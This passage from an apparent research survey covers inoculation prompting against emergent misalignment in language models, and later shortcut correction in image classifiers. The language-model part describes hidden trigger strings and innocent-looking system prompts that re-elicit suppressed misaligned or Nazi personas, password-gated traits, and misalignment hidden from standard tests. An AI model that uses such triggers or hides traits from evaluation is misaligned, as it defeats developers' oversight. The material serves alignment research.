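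They think inoculation mostly targets the named trait when it works well, but they can't say how much of a typical result comes from that and how much comes from conditionalization. Their models were small, and each result came from a single training run.

There is also direct evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters. Without the first stage of training, "You are Alice." failed to confine German to prompts containing it, and the placebo for insecure code failed too, so not just any fixed sentence works. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than prompts about cheating.

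*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that prompts asking for the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the experimenters restored the inoculation prompt at test time. If the model had only tied its misbehaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have brought back all of the misbehaviour.

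Both effects seem real, and their balance varies from one experiment to the next. A comparison with no added prompt can't separate them on its own. An experiment also needs an irrelevant prompt of similar length as a control, and a measure of how much of the wanted behaviour the model learned.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

Conditionalization also means that if the model has tied a trait to the inoculation prompt, similar prompts may bring the trait back after training. Tan and colleagues noticed this in their first experiments, where even the prompt "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model broadly misaligned.

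Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cues systematically. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code after the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Some innocent system prompts, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", then produced misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Across all the prompts they tried, including the inoculation prompt itself, the misalignment rate reached 31%.

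In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, all in a distinctive format. When asked to use this format, the model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, four of these models never gave that name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation training. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases.

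The results varied a lot between training runs, and one of the ten inoculations failed altogether. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might have, suppressed the persona in every run. Only system prompts very close to it brought the persona back. The wording therefore affects how well the trait stays hidden and how easily someone can trigger it by accident.

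Similar wording doesn't fully predict which prompts will be triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce just before the model answers. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour it brought back. Activation similarity predicted this better than text similarity did. Developers could perhaps use activation similarity to find triggers whose wording looks unrelated to the inoculation prompt.

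One possible remedy is to have the model write its own training answers under the inoculation prompt. Because the prompt already produces those answers, training changes the model less. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of two similar prompts, one harmless and one asking for correct answers. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

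Including the reasoning that led to each wrong answer also helped. With the inoculation prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time after ordinary training on another model's answers, and 3.1% after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning included. But much of this drop may have come from the format, because training on the reasoning model's answers without the reasoning already lowered the rate to 6.3%.

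Dubiński and colleagues think these differences partly explain the better results at Anthropic, where the model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. They add that hacking a test is less strongly associated with evil than a Nazi persona is, so the prompt has less to overcome. Anthropic also left the inoculation prompt, the strongest known trigger, out of its tests. Dubiński and colleagues did not run any reinforcement learning, so this explanation remains untested.

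Using an invented word instead of ordinary ones doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches a model a new token as a label for unsafe training data, at a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Every cue that contained the token still raised misalignment in the finished model. Misalignment often rose even with a negated instruction or with English synonyms in place of the token, though the effect's strength varied widely between runs.

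### Harmless data can leave triggers too

Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they tried to fix the data instead. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions with and without a cue, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | With cue, 20% insecure code | With cue, 90% insecure code |
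|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even models trained mostly on insecure code looked safe without the cue, but when it was present, a model trained on 80% harmless data was misaligned about a quarter of the time. The harmless conversations had apparently taught the models to behave well in conversation, but not when the request looked like a programming task.

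In a second version, the good and bad examples were much more alike. All were recipes, and every fish recipe but no others included a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It sometimes gave misaligned answers when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, for example 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

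Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding cue was 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight test questions.

In these experiments, both inoculation and added data could hide a trait from a standard test. The experiments don't show which method is better, because the datasets and cues differed. The added harmless data left a correlation intact, since all the bad examples, and none of the harmless ones, were about code or fish. Adding secure code and safe fish recipes would target that correlation, as counterfactual examples do, but a developer would first have to notice what the bad examples had in common. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the harmless examples that worked best against emergent misalignment for Kaczér and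 colleagues may have the same weakness, though these experiments didn't test those examples with such cues.

### Inoculating only the examples that need it

If only some examples show the unwanted trait, a developer can inoculate just those, and the clean examples then show the model how to behave without the prompt. Tan and colleagues tested a simple version by training a model on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples, the model later answered reliably in French.

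In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) developed this for data with few clean examples. In their main tests, 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They used six pairs of traits, such as technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice, and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Stratified inoculation puts the inoculation prompt before all the mixed examples. The clean examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the trait, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The method also repeats the clean examples until they make up 25% of training.

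In all six tests, models trained with stratified inoculation showed the unwanted trait less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't ask for it. On average, they also learned more of the wanted trait. Part of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples, but stratified inoculation still did better when ordinary inoculation repeated them just as often. The remaining difference came only from the prompts on the clean examples.

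Dymkiewicz and colleagues also compared their method with changing the data:

| Training data | Result compared with stratified inoculation |
|---|---|
| Only the 5% of clean examples | Much less of the wanted trait |
| The same 5%, repeated to match the training length | More of the wanted trait than without repetition, but many poor or invalid answers |
| A full set of different clean examples, 20 times as many | Slightly more of the wanted trait, and less of the unwanted trait across varied prompts |

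Filtering therefore discarded too much useful data, and a complete clean dataset was still the better choice where one was available. With a standard prompt, stratified inoculation came close to the clean dataset on both traits. In the tests with harmful advice, it had slightly lower rates of emergent misalignment than the clean dataset, although the clean examples contained no harmful advice.

The developer still has to sort the examples into clean and inoculated ones. The unwanted trait spread much more when the researchers put bad answers among the clean examples, while putting clean answers among the inoculated ones had little effect on its spread. A developer should therefore count an example as clean only when fairly sure of it. Even a clean set of 1% was useful with enough repetition. But the sorting errors in these tests were random, and a real classifier might always miss the same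 subtle form of a trait.

A model trained with stratified inoculation can still show the trait when someone asks for it. To make this less likely, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers after the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the trait appeared less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also tied the trait to a password in the prompt. Without the right password, the model showed much less of the trait, even when given the inoculation prompt. An operator could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. The researchers didn't search for prompts that would get around either measure.

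### When nobody knows what to name

Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation of inoculation that the unwanted behaviour must be known in advance. A general prompt can sometimes overcome this limitation. For example, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked on a dataset expressing a liking for recorder solos, even though it would be hard to predict that such data makes a model malicious.

Tan and colleagues also tested a hidden trigger. They mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code, and added an unusual string of characters to the request in each insecure example. Without inoculation, the model became misaligned whenever the string appeared. A prompt that described an assistant as evil only when it saw "an unusual token" largely prevented this, while a prompt that just called the assistant evil was much less effective. The developer needed to suspect that there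 was a trigger, but didn't need to know the string or which examples contained it.

Vague prompts are less reliable in other cases. With the restaurant reviews, prompts that specified exactly which reviews to rate higher worked better than vaguer ones. When Riché and Warncke trained a small model on insecure code, a prompt describing general misalignment had no effect. Researchers have therefore begun to generate the prompts automatically, either by having a language model audit the training data or by analysing it with sparse autoencoders. A person could then check a proposed name, which is easier than thinking of one. Bhalla and colleagues' earlier finding that autoencoder components can predict most of what a model will learn from preference data makes this approach seem plausible.

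### Combining inoculation with better pretraining data

Developers can also change the data much earlier, through alignment pretraining. They curate the text from which a model first learns language, for example by including more text in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that the model will later resist bad examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this improved models' behaviour before fine-tuning but gave no meaningful protection against emergent misalignment. All four models tested became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets, whatever their pretraining data.

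Later documents don't seem to substitute for the prompt either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

Inoculation works on models with curated pretraining. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares two such models with one pretrained on unfiltered data, all with 6.9 billion parameters. Without inoculation, emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning was between 6.6% and 7.3% in all three. With a strong inoculation prompt, it fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. A statistical test showed that the effect of inoculation was the same in the curated and unfiltered models to within 3 percentage points. That margin is fairly loose for an effect of about 7 points, but there was no sign that the two methods interfered with each other. Nearly all of the protection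 against emergent misalignment in this experiment came from the prompt rather than the curated data.

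## How much human work each way takes

A developer can name an unwanted trait for a whole dataset with one sentence in the training prompt. Correcting an image classifier usually takes more work, because the unwanted feature can appear in a different place in each picture and someone has to mark it. The total time depends on how long each mark takes and how many marks the method needs.

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues compared naming unwanted features with adding data on the same tasks. They tested five methods that change the training loss and one that adds edited pictures.

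### One loop, six corrections

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* describes an interactive loop of selecting training pictures, explaining the model's predictions, getting a person's corrections and revising the model. All six methods fit into a similar loop.

| Method | What it does with the mask |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Penalises the input gradient at marked pixels, as Ross and colleagues did |
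| GradCAM penalty | Penalises marked regions that show up in GradCAM, a coarse heat map taken from the last convolutional layer |
| Influence penalty | Penalises marked pixels using both the input gradient and an estimate of how changing a training picture would change the trained model |
| CDEP | Splits the output into the marked region's contribution and everything else, and penalises the marked region's part |
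| HINT | Rewards the network when its GradCAM heat map matches a mask of the relevant region |
| Counterexamples | Adds a copy of the picture with the marked pixels randomised and the label unchanged |

Friedrich and colleagues picked the pictures at random and used masks that already existed or that they could generate because they had added the grey squares themselves. Nobody marked anything by hand for these experiments, so the results show how many masks each method needs but not how long people would take to draw them.

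The next table gives test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, Decoy Fashion-MNIST (the same design with small pictures of clothing), and the ISIC skin images. The last column gives training time on Decoy MNIST.

| Correction | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 s |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 s |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 s |
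| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 s |

On both decoy datasets, networks trained with the gradient penalty or with counterexamples were nearly as accurate as a network trained without any squares, which scored 98.8% on one dataset and 89.1% on the other. Training with counterexamples was much faster than training with the gradient penalty, because counterexamples only double the amount of data.

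HINT did not help on the clothing pictures, and Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to its use of rewards instead of penalties. But when they gave HINT masks covering only part of the relevant region, accuracy on the same dataset rose by 21 points. Rewards can therefore work on this dataset, and the failure with complete masks remains unexplained.

The comparison probably makes the five loss-based methods look better than they are. Each has a strength setting, λ, which counterexamples don't need. Friedrich and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the unskewed test set, and developers often don't have such a set. The best value ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000, and for HINT it was 1,000 on the digits and 0.1 on the clothing.

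No method improved accuracy on the skin images. The GradCAM penalty reduced the share of the coloured patches that GradCAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%, which Friedrich and colleagues count as a sign that the correction worked. However, they also tested the networks on a second set that had the same cancers but included patches in the benign images. On this set, the network with the GradCAM penalty scored 92.3% and the uncorrected network scored 93.0%. Both scored 88.4% without patches. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the heat map much more than it changed the network's use of the patches.

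### How many masks, and how complete

Each decoy dataset has 60,000 training pictures. Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

A likely reason is that each copy counts as only one more example. With 50 masks, only 50 of the 60,050 pictures would be copies, so a network could memorise those and use the squares for the rest. A developer can compensate for having few masks by raising λ. They could also make many copies from each mask, with a new random shade each time, which takes no extra human work. Friedrich and colleagues made one copy per mask, so their result may overstate how many masks counterexamples need.

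They also tested incorrect masks. Half masks covered half of the region, and misplaced masks were small rectangles that touched neither the digit nor the square. The table shows the change in accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points.

| Masks | Gradient penalty | GradCAM penalty | Influence penalty | CDEP | HINT | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |
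| Half | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
| Misplaced | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Empty | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

With half masks, counterexamples kept only a third of their gain, because the other half of the square stayed in every copy and still revealed the digit. The gradient penalty kept almost all of its gain, although the network could in principle have used the unmarked half. The likely reason it didn't is that its 5×5-pixel filters were larger than the 4×4 squares, which makes it hard to ignore one half and use the other. If so, we shouldn't expect the penalty to work as well when a mask misses a separate object, such as a second watermark.

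Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones for every method except counterexamples. This overstates how well the GradCAM penalty works with incomplete masks, which cut its gain by about half. On the clothing pictures, the influence penalty's gain also fell from 29.3 points to 16, and the gradient penalty's from 31.1 to 24.2.

People often notice a shortcut only after training. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks for 50 passes through the data without correction, then switched on each method. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence penalty, so a developer doesn't always have to retrain from scratch.

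### When the masks make no difference

On Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained 17.8 points with misplaced masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its success there doesn't show that it used the information in the masks. On the clothing pictures, it gained 12.2 points with misplaced masks and 18.4 with correct ones. Friedrich and colleagues regard this as a failed sanity check.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found the same problem with HINT on a harder task, answering questions about photographs. In the dataset, the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. The uncorrected model scored 40.1%. HINT raised this to 48.2% with maps of the regions that people considered important, 48.0% with the same maps inverted, and 48.1% with random regions.

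Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the maps and pushed the model's scores for all answers towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples, which gave 48.9% accuracy. They think all these versions help by making the model fit its training data less closely, so that it guesses common answers less often. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a dataset where the common answers stayed the same between training and testing, it also lowered accuracy on held-out questions, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

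A developer can check whether the masks need to be correct by training once with masks in random places. If accuracy rises as much as it does with correct masks, there is no reason to pay people for correct ones.

### Training against one heat map

To see whether the corrections also changed the explanations, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of each grey square the heat maps still highlighted. They made the heat maps with input gradients, GradCAM and LIME. These are the results on Decoy MNIST.

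| Training | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| GradCAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty worked best on the kind of heat map it penalized, because training lowers only the quantity in the loss. GradCAM combines activations from deep in the network, and LIME hides whole patches of the picture, so both can still highlight a square where the input gradient is zero, as it was in the sine model.

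The remaining LIME scores probably don't mean that the network still relied heavily on the squares, because after the gradient penalty it scored 98.8% on test pictures with random squares, the same as a network trained without squares. Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. In one example, GradCAM did not highlight the square for the uncorrected network, although the network's test accuracy showed that it was using the shortcut.

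*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) combined several corrections in explanatory interactive learning (XIL), the loop described above. Using the gradient and GradCAM penalties together reduced the highlighted share to 0.0% for input gradients and 3.1% for GradCAM, but the share was still 29.6% for LIME. Accuracy was no better than with the gradient penalty alone.

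On the clothing pictures, adding counterexamples to the other methods raised HINT from 58.2% to 87.3% and CDEP from 76.7% to 86.1%, about what counterexamples achieved alone. The gradient penalty stayed at about 89%. So a developer who already has masks can gain a lot by adding counterexamples to a weak method, but not to a strong one.

### One label per scan

Sometimes the human work of labeling is already done. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, for example, so a developer who wants a model to ignore it has a label for every scan. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares ways of using such labels.

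The experiments used handwritten digits, where the unwanted feature was stroke thickness; chest X-rays, where it was the patient's sex; and retina scans, where it was an artificial noise pattern. The unwanted feature matched the correct answer in 95% of the training images. The hardest test used images with this relationship reversed.

The data-centred correction was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups. The model-centred corrections tried to separate the unwanted feature from the relevant ones inside the network. Most of them encoded each image as four numbers, with one pair (z₁) for predicting the diagnosis and another (z₂) for predicting the unwanted feature. They added

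λ · D(z₁, z₂)

to the loss, where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. Distance correlation and mutual information are two such measures. Adversarial training instead uses one shared set of numbers and trains the network so that a second classifier can't recover the unwanted feature from it.

The table gives the AUC on the reversed test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

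| Correction | Digits | X-rays | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing alone gave most of the improvement. Adding distance correlation made a clear difference only on the retina scans, and the gap on the X-rays was much smaller than the variation between runs. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing, and over 8 hours on the digits, compared with 1 minute.

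Rebalancing alone left more of the unwanted feature in the network than rebalancing with distance correlation. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the two numbers meant for the X-ray diagnosis 85% of the time without any correction, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. Müller and Berens therefore recommend the combination, which needs no further labels and took only 3 minutes to train on the X-rays.

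They also varied how closely the unwanted feature matched the answer in training. On the digits, no correction helped much until the match exceeded 85%, so labelling a weakly correlated feature may not be worth the effort. But on the X-rays, several methods helped when the match was between 70% and 85%.

### What a mark, a label and an edit cost

For everyday photographs, *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) assumes 1 second to say whether a kind of object is present, 7 seconds to draw a box around an object and 79 seconds to draw a full mask. The first Segment Anything model, which outlines objects from clicks or boxes, has since cut the time a person needs to make a mask to about 14 seconds, according to *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024).

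At these rates, marking all 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds would take roughly this long:

| Work per picture | Time each | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| Label for land or water | 1 second | 80 minutes |
| Box around the bird | 7 seconds | 9 hours |
| Mask with Segment Anything | 14 seconds | 19 hours |
| Mask by hand | 79 seconds | 105 hours |

Few methods need a mask for every picture, though. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the pictures can be enough for their neighbourhood penalty. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* reports that adding boxes to a random 1% of the perfectly matched bird pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. That would be about 48 boxes, or less than six minutes of work. The model still misclassified nearly half of its worst group, but group labels couldn't have helped on this dataset.

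The boxes don't have to be precise either. On another set of photographs, making them up to 50% larger hardly changed how much of the heat map fell on the object, as long as the penalty didn't force the model to use the whole box. This test measured only the heat maps, so the effect of larger boxes on shortcuts is less certain.

Medical images are harder to mark because the work needs an expert. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) rules out drawing a mask for every skin image because it would take too much work.

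A person may no longer need to draw anything for objects with everyday names. *SAM 3* (2025) introduces a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "bird", and outlines every matching object in a picture. Someone would still have to check the outlines, but would mainly just supply one name per class, similar to SpuFix, which took about 45 seconds of human work per class. Since a penalty and a new background can both use the same outlines, choosing between naming features and adding data may hardly affect how much work it takes to mark pictures.

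The difference is much larger for text. Kaushik and colleagues report that workers spent about 5 minutes rewriting each film review and 4 minutes on each sentence for the inference task. At that rate, the 1,707 edited reviews in the training set would have taken about 142 hours. Each edit cost $0.65, each check of an edited sentence pair cost $0.15, and the whole study cost $10,778.

Labelling an example costs far less than editing one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with human workers and $0.001 with GPT-5.2. The human price is about an eighth of what an edit cost, although the tasks and years differ. This price gap strengthens the objection by Huang and colleagues that edits did no better than an equal number of ordinary examples. Language models could presumably write edits cheaply too, but someone would have to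 check that the edits changed the right thing.

### Judging edits instead of making them

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best in the tests by Delzer and Bender, also saves human work. The teacher only judges edits made by a program, so a person doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance or draw anything.

In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a human teacher judged three rounds of 100 edited images of ovary follicles. Before the correction, the program that edited the images could change the network's answer just by changing a follicle's size. Afterwards, its edits were attempts to remove the cells that really distinguish the two types of follicle. The experimenters had no unskewed data for measuring accuracy in this case.

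Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, measured average accuracy across groups on five datasets. The penalty in the table applies to a concept direction inside the network.

| Dataset | No correction | Group DRO | Last layer retrained | Penalty on a direction | Judged edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares on a background | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
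| Smiling, with a copyright tag | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour slides | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovary follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Judged edits did better than the other correction methods on four of the five datasets, even though those methods received perfect group labels. The edits also worked when the correlation was perfect. But as in the tests by Delzer and Bender, the teacher was another network, which can judge thousands of pictures without human work. Bender and colleagues say that human judgement becomes impractical at that scale. They tried a human teacher only on the squares, where the human improved the model, though less than the network did.

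A teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the model to guessing, so this method, unlike CDEP with misplaced masks, clearly depends on the feedback. It also depends on the program that makes the edits. With any of three older programs, accuracy on the tumour slides was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than without correction.

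## What happens when the list of named features is incomplete

Most estimates of human work assume that someone already knows which features to mark. But real data can contain several spurious features, and a developer may have noticed only one.

If a mask covers only half of a grey square, a developer who knows about the square can draw a better mask. The problem is harder if the pictures also contain a watermark that nobody has noticed, because no mask, label or edit refers to it. The model may keep using the watermark as before, or use it more once it can't rely on the square.

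### Cars with two misleading cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test this. A model has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a stop sign or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures, or 20.

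The researchers trained a standard image network and measured how much its accuracy dropped from the usual mix of pictures to unusual ones. With ordinary training, the network scored 97.6% on the usual mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when the background was unusual, 11.2 points when the object was unusual, and 69.2 points when both were.

They then tried several group methods, with labels for both cues or for only one. The table gives the points lost, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

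| Training | Cues labelled | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None in training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
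| Last layer retrained | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last layer retrained | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

With labels for only one cue, every method made the network rely less on that cue and more on the other. The worst case was subsampling with only the object labelled, where the background loss rose to 60.2 points. This may be partly because subsampling discards so much data. Balancing the objects leaves 800 pictures, of which only about 40 have an unusual background, compared with 400 in the full set.

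Labelling both cues avoided this, but subsampling then left about 80 pictures, and accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

Retraining only the last layer corrected the model's reliance on the labelled cue less than subsampling did, but it also did less harm with the other cue. Both methods used the same balanced data, so the difference comes from leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues call last-layer retraining the more conservative choice when some shortcuts may be unknown.

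Methods that guess the groups from a model's mistakes have the same problem. The guessed groups mostly captured one cue, either the background or the object, depending on when the first model stopped training. After one pass through the data, that model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its mistakes were mainly on examples with unusual backgrounds. After two passes, it followed the two cues about equally. When the first model stopped after one pass, *Just Train Twice* reduced the background loss to 8.1 points and raised the object loss to 13.3. When it stopped after two, the background loss rose to 23.3 and the object loss fell to 5.3.

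### How one cue can hide another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this effect with a linear model in which each cue is right or wrong independently of the others. Suppose the car's shape indicates the right type 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. The background and the object are each right 95% of the time, or 19 to 1. A model that has learned these odds multiplies them when the cues agree and divides them when they conflict.

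The next table gives the model's odds in favour of the right answer when the shape points the right way.

| Picture | Model uses all three | Model ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background and object | 3,249 to 1 | 171 to 1 |
| Unusual background | 9 to 1 | 171 to 1 |
| Unusual object | 9 to 1 | 9 to 19 |
| Both unusual | 9 to 361 | 9 to 19 |

When a picture has a misleading object but a helpful background, the two cancel out and the model classifies the picture correctly by shape. Once the model ignores the background, the object outweighs the shape, so the model gets these pictures wrong. When the object and background are both misleading, which is the worst case, the model's odds for the correct label still improve from 9:361 to 9:19.

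Alavi proves that, in the linear model, randomising one more spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since every method with one cue labelled did better than ordinary training when both cues were unusual. A developer who looked only at the worst group would see an improvement and miss the new errors in other groups. Those errors may matter more in practice, because pictures with one unusual cue were far more common in the training data than pictures with two.

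In this model, an incomplete list is enough when the core feature outweighs all the spurious features left off the list combined. For example, if the shape were right 99% of the time, its odds of 99 to 1 would outweigh a misleading object, so correcting only the background would be enough.

### Changing the data can have the same effect

Data augmentation can also make a model rely more on a cue that nobody named. CutMix, a common method, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. On UrbanCars, it reduced the object loss from 11.2 to 4.8 points but nearly tripled the background loss, from 15.3 to 45.0. Li and colleagues suggest the background loss rose because the background often fills more of a picture than the object does, so labels based on area favour the background. CutMix isn't designed to break any particular correlation,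 so this result is only weak evidence about targeted edits.

They also tested a targeted method, which replaces everything outside a box around the car with random noise and separately greys out the car. This eliminated the object loss, and the background loss was 16.0 points, close to the 15.3 with ordinary training. Someone might conclude that targeted edits don't change a model's reliance on unnamed features, while group labels increase it.

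One method on one dataset can't support that conclusion. The noise also replaced most of the background, so this test effectively named the background as an unwanted feature. Surprisingly, the network didn't come to rely on the background less. Perhaps the parts of it left inside the box were enough to sustain that reliance.

Alavi ran a cleaner test with edits that each changed exactly one feature. The test used a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time and a watermark matched the bird 90% of the time. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and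 to 98.2% with both randomised.

The side effect was much larger in another experiment with more cues, where a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted cues, such as a coloured border. When edits randomised four of the cues, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Targeted edits can therefore increase a network's reliance on unnamed features.

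There is less evidence about explanation penalties. Li and colleagues tested one, RobustViT, which uses object outlines to move a network's heat maps away from the background. On ImageNet, the background loss fell from 5.4 to 5.0 points, but the loss from an added watermark rose from 6.7 to 7.4. These changes are small, and the watermark covered the objects, so a background mask couldn't exclude it.

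Human edits can break correlations that nobody has listed, as the reversed film reviews did, but Joshi and He found that such edits can also strengthen existing shortcuts.

### The watermark in ImageNet

The watermark is a good example of a feature missing from the list. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Versions of CLIP also gained 12 to 16 points in accuracy on cartons, probably because their much larger training sets contained such pictures too.

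The researchers then retrained the last layer of a network with edits aimed at one cue at a time. The table's carton column shows how much a watermark raised accuracy on cartons, so smaller is better. The texture column shows how much accuracy fell when a program repainted the pictures in the style of paintings.

| Edits in training | Carton gain | Texture loss | Background loss |
|---|---|---|---|
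| None | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each edit helped with the cue it targeted, but the texture and background edits increased reliance on the watermark for recognising cartons. The texture edits repaint the training pictures but keep the outlines of the characters, and this can make a faint watermark easier to see.

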